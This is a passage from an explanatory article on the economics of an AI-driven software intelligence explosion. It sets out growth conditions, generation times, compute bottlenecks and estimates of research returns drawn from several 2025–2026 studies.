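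Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with λ = 0.75 and a first doubling time of six months.

| β | Fifth doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | Efficiency after 1 year (start = 1) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 57 | 236,000 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 29 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 21 |

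In the first row, efficiency becomes infinite after 38 months. Yet after one year the three cases differ by less than the usual error in measuring software progress.

With the whole economy's β of 2.4, each doubling would take three times as long as the last. But the β for transistor density is 0.2, well below any plausible λ, so AI software could meet the condition even though technology as a whole does not.

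The feedback is weaker while people still do part of the work. When AI does half the research, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises total research labour by only 0.5 percent. At that share, progress in this field therefore accelerates by itself only if λ is more than twice β.

### How long one round of improvement takes

In the equation, every discovery immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

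Suppose software efficiency starts at 1 and each generation takes one year and adds the square of the current level. Efficiency rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If efficiency instead grew continuously at a yearly rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity at the end of the first year. With a fixed generation time, efficiency stays finite at every date, however quickly the steps grow.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In an example Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

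Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI systems can improve a model's tools, instructions and other surrounding software within seconds, but this software accounts for a small part of the model's research ability.

If the time between AI generations stops shrinking and each generation is better than the last by a constant percentage, growth settles at a constant rate. For example, AI research labour would double every year if a new generation arrived each month and was 6 percent better than the last. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, then continue for a while at a faster constant rate, and level off as software approaches its limits.

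If an AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, this acceleration would not imply a singularity. Ord points out that a singularity depends on how returns behave at every later level of capability, which no finite set of measurements can show.

### Whether software progress outpaces research effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate the strength of the feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. When research and efficiency both grow steadily, r equals λ/β, so the condition for an explosion is r > 1.

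They illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (six, then 18), the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

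Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system of a given quality fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months (95 percent interval 5 to 14), and the amount of text a dollar buys doubled every 3.6 months. The price figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settle on a doubling time of about six months.

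Research effort grew more slowly in most of the fields they examined. The table gives their central estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. Image recognition is closer to modern AI, but its estimate has a wide range, from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate is also based on the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

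Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that training efficiency doesn't capture, such as new abilities and better use of tools. The range falls to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips is fixed. Both adjustments rest largely on judgement. The estimate of r can also change severalfold depending on whose research is counted, as the estimates of β for AI software did. The data therefore make an explosion plausible but do not show that r is above 1.

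The loop can be very fast even when each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a gain of about 30-fold in under a year. Nine doublings take 3.2 years, compared with nine years at one doubling a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings after the same first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Experiments also need chips

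These estimates come from a period in which laboratories had more computing power every year. One objection is that if progress needs large experiments and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers will eventually run out of experiments to work with. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this objection as one of the strongest.

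How serious this is depends on σ, the ease with which research labour can replace computing for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case:

| Substitution between labour and experiments | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × weight of labour > β |
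| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

In the last case, improvements would have to become easier to find as software advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have produced explosive growth.

They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. A company that can easily use experiments in place of staff should respond by buying far more computing per employee. In the data, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing went with 2.6 percent more computing per employee. That puts σ at about 2.6, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

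A second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Because the models grew quickly, these experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra labour cannot replace experiments at all.

Neither estimate is strong, since there are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, so the estimate of zero is weak evidence. The first version would make substitution look easier than it was, because the better performance of larger models also led companies to buy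 more computing.

Forethought argues that better software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. But this does not help if the useful experiments are on models near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that more efficient software increases the effective computing power for experiments and for leading models by the same factor, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

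Small experiments are a more promising way round the problem. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. If experiments of that size are informative enough, researchers can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But this is a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating when σ is below 1, researchers would have to keep learning more from the same amount of computing.

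### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In the equation S = C × A, all software progress counts as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, so raising it works like adding AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

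Automating more research tasks and adding more AI researchers each have a limited effect without the other. If AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort only 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do every task but its total research labour is fixed and equal to that of the human staff, research effort is at most twice what people achieve alone.

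With fixed computing, an explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research effort. Tadepalli calls the number of times efficiency doubles the efficiency returns, and the number of times the ceiling doubles the capability returns. Both have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli combines four estimates into an annual efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

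The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from using more computing power in training. This gives capability returns of 3.45. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise them to about 4.1, but that would not make an explosion much more likely, because efficiency is the tighter constraint.

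Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion.

Those ranges are wide because researchers disagree so much about efficiency. One of the four estimates comes from retraining older model designs. In that estimate, most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help only as models get larger. The gain that does not depend on size is 2.6-fold over the whole period, which would put efficiency returns at 0.1. At the other extreme, Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold yearly gain in useful output per dollar would put returns at about 3.2 if it all came from software. The low estimate is especially relevant when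 chips are fixed, because gains that depend on larger models would then be hard to repeat.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so the objection from Whitfill and Wu's second estimate still stands. In the model, AI also never does all the research, and an AI with better judgement than any person counts only as a cheaper researcher.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a better model speeds up research on the next one. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For AI progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain has raised it by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents.

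By that estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues find signs that it is getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, because AI can speed up research a great deal while progress still depends on growing supplies of chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues add that models could improve rapidly at optimising AI benchmarks without becoming much more useful elsewhere, in which case an explosion in AI research might have little effect on the economy.

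### Software, chips, general research and output

Besides improving software, research can increase the supply of AI researchers by improving chips, which provides more computing per dollar. General research also raises output, and a richer economy can spend more on chips and laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) combines these effects in one model.

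A simplified version shows how the links add up. AI research labour is the product of software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending on chips. Suppose spending is a fixed share of output, the number of human researchers is constant, and σ between human and AI work is 1. Growth is then explosive if

f × (r_software + r_chips + r_general / (1 − α)) > 1

Here f is the share of research that AI does. If AI labour grows by 1 percent, research effort grows by f percent. The three r terms give the percentage gain in each technology from 1 percent more research effort, once growth has settled. Dividing the last r term by 1 − α, where α is again capital's share of income, accounts for capital accumulation.

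With illustrative values, the chip link matters most. Image recognition data suggests a value of 1.4 for software. For chips, Forethought cites an estimate of about 5, because the cost of computing on graphics chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending between 2006 and 2022. For general research, 0.3125 divided by 0.6 gives 0.52. The three values add up to 6.9, so growth becomes explosive once AI does about 14 percent of research in all three areas. The threshold is 20 percent if AI works only on chips and 71 percent if it works only on software.

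The calibration by Davidson and colleagues gives similar thresholds of 13 percent automation everywhere or 20 percent automation of chip research alone. These thresholds seem surprisingly low because chips have improved so much for each doubling of research effort. They depend heavily on that record, which Forethought thinks may overstate the returns. If the chip term were 2.5 instead of 5, the thresholds in the simplified version would rise to 23 percent everywhere or 40 percent for chip research alone.

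A fixed threshold also requires σ to be at least 1. If σ is lower, growth can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining human tasks. If feedback is just above the threshold, growth could speed up slowly and stay almost normal for decades, much as it did in Jones and Tonetti's private-business simulation.

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity in about six years. Ord argues that a model can do this only if it sets no ceiling on technology and no minimum on how long feedback takes. Feedback through real chips is slow, because engineers have to design a better chip, factories have to make it and data centres have to install it before it can run any AI researchers. If each round took two years, six years would allow only three. The six-year figure therefore shows how strong the feedback could be without delays, but it is a poor guide to when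 a singularity might happen.

### What could end a yearly doubling

If λ is smaller than β, software research cannot sustain a doubling by itself, but it reduces the amount of new computing that a doubling needs. With AI doing all the software research and experiments posing no bottleneck, research labour settles at

growth of S = growth of computing / (1 − r)

where r is λ/β for software. The table shows what it would take to double research labour every year. It assumes that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, and that research keeps a constant share of all computing.

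| r for software | Computing multiplies each year by | Spending multiplies each year by | Spending after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.4 |

If software stops improving, money becomes a limit within the decade. The rental value of US AI computing was about $220 billion in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's figures. A 51-fold rise would take it to $11 trillion, more than a third of the present US economy. If r is 0.5, better chips supply most of the extra computing, and spending hardly has to grow.

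Computing and software progress may not be as separate as they are in the table. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could constrain the supply of computing, and that past software progress depended on growth in computing. A shortage of power could therefore both slow the installation of chips and lower r. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect rapid technological progress to expand industry rapidly. That would ease the shortage, but only after companies had built the new factories and power plants.

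Software efficiency must also have a limit, since every program needs some computing to do useful work. Forethought thinks this limit is probably far above the efficiency of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computing than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests much room for improvement. Ord lists several other limits that progress could reach sooner. For example, neural networks may be far less efficient than the best possible design, and there may be too little data to train some skills.

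Software efficiency reaches its limit sooner when the feedback is faster. Suppose efficiency can still improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. If r is 0.5 and research labour doubles every year, software supplies half of each doubling, so its ten doublings take 20 years. In the explosive case with β at 0.5, they take 31 months.

A short explosion in research labour could still advance technology as a whole more than a steady doubling. Suppose research labour across the economy jumped 1,024-fold and then stopped growing. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the next ten years would bring 134 years of progress at the old pace. Spreading the same increase over ten yearly doublings would bring 81 years. Both figures hold only if laboratories and other inputs keep up with the AI researchers.

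Forethought suggests that governments might also aim for steady exponential growth in AI capabilities, tightening rules when progress speeds up and relaxing them when it slows, as many did with COVID restrictions. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion. But the 95 percent range for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell from present data whether such a cut would be unnecessary or far too small.
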